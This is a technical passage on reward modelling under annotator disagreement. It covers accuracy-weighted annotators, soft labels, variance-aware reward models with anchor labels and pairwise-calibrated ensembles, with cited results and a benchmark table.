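An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who guesses has a weight of zero. The model infers the right answers from the annotators' agreement with one another, so nobody needs to know them in advance.

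Weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy is sensible if disagreement comes mainly from carelessness. If annotators have different values, the model treats dissent as error. Suppose a minority agrees with everyone else on half the pairs and consistently takes the opposite side on the rest. Its members would appear right about 50% of the time, so their votes would get almost no weight, even on the pairs where they know most. Asking people to label some pairs again would help a developer tell dissent from error.

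### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who preferred a response. If three of four annotators choose A, the soft label is 0.75, and the Bradley–Terry model learns a score gap of about 1.1. Training on the four individual labels would have the same effect. A majority label would record only that A won, which pushes the gap as high as the model allows. Soft labels avoid this loss of information, but they do not protect against skew or unequal spread.

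Developers don't need several labels per pair to predict these shares. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to estimate what share of people would prefer a response. Using 50,000 labels each time, they compared ten labels on each of 5,000 pairs with one label on each of 50,000 pairs. The mean squared error was 0.097 with ten labels per pair and 0.076 with one. The training methods also differed, and the labels came from an AI model playing various personas, so real annotators might give a different result.

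### Variance-aware reward models

A variance-aware model predicts a mean reward r and a standard deviation s for each response. With bell-shaped rewards that vary independently between responses,

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model can then attribute a narrow win to disagreement instead of a small difference in quality.

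Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this in 2023 on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels, 77% for the harmlessness labels and only 53% for the two combined, so the model detected the conflict without information about its source. But the conflict came from the annotators' instructions, so the result doesn't show whether people with the same instructions differ.

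In this approach, doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine their scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding two anchor labels per response, which record whether its reward exceeds a low and a high threshold. For example, with thresholds of 0 and 1, if 84% of people rate a response above 0 and 50% rate it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% rate it above 0 and 50% still rate it above 1, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

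The table shows the accuracy of reward models with 3 billion parameters on two benchmarks. RewardBench mostly tests whether a model can identify the better of two responses chosen by researchers, while PPE-P uses ordinary users' preferences.

| Model | Trained on MultiPref: RewardBench | Trained on MultiPref: PPE-P | Trained on HelpSteer3: RewardBench | Trained on HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
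| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, anchors from an AI judge | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Predicting variance without anchors gave no consistent advantage. Anchors helped a lot on RewardBench, but on users' preferences the anchored method scored half a point higher than plain soft labels in one case and a point lower in the other. Part of the gain from anchors may come from the AI judge's knowledge of what makes a good response. The judge also gave each response a single score, which can't show how much people disagree about it.

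Even with perfect anchors, the model would still rank A first in the example with the 30% minority, because its bell curves are symmetric. It would also count people's inconsistency as variance, so a response with a high s may divide people or just leave them unsure.

### Pairwise-calibrated ensembles

A developer can train several reward models that disagree as often as people do, instead of one that compromises between them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) calls such an ensemble pairwise calibrated. If 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. Training requires the share of annotators who preferred each response, but not their identities or groups. The developer can then train one chatbot per reward model and let users choose between them, or show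 users several answers.

Halpern and colleagues prove that if each of k reward models copied the preferences of a randomly chosen annotator, the mean squared error in the predicted shares would be at most 1/(4k). A small ensemble of 25 models could therefore bring it down to at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. The number of models needed doesn't depend on whether people form classes or vary continuously.

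Real annotators' full preferences are unknown, so the researchers build the ensemble one model at a time. Each new reward model learns from the errors of the existing ones, and the researchers then adjust all the weights. On MultiPref, HelpSteer2, TL;DR and a dataset with simulated annotators, ensembles of two to four reward models often predicted the shares better than was possible for any single model that always picks one side. Such a model is easy to beat because its squared error on a 60–40 split is at least 0.16, whereas a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels could predict 60% and have no error. The researchers did not compare their ensembles with a Bradley–Terry model of this kind.

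The reward models in an ensemble aren't types of annotator either, because many different ensembles match the same shares. The method also assumes that each annotator has a fixed ranking, so it treats noise as a difference of opinion. If everyone were indifferent between two responses and picked at random, half the reward models in a calibrated ensemble would still score one response higher, and half would score the other higher.
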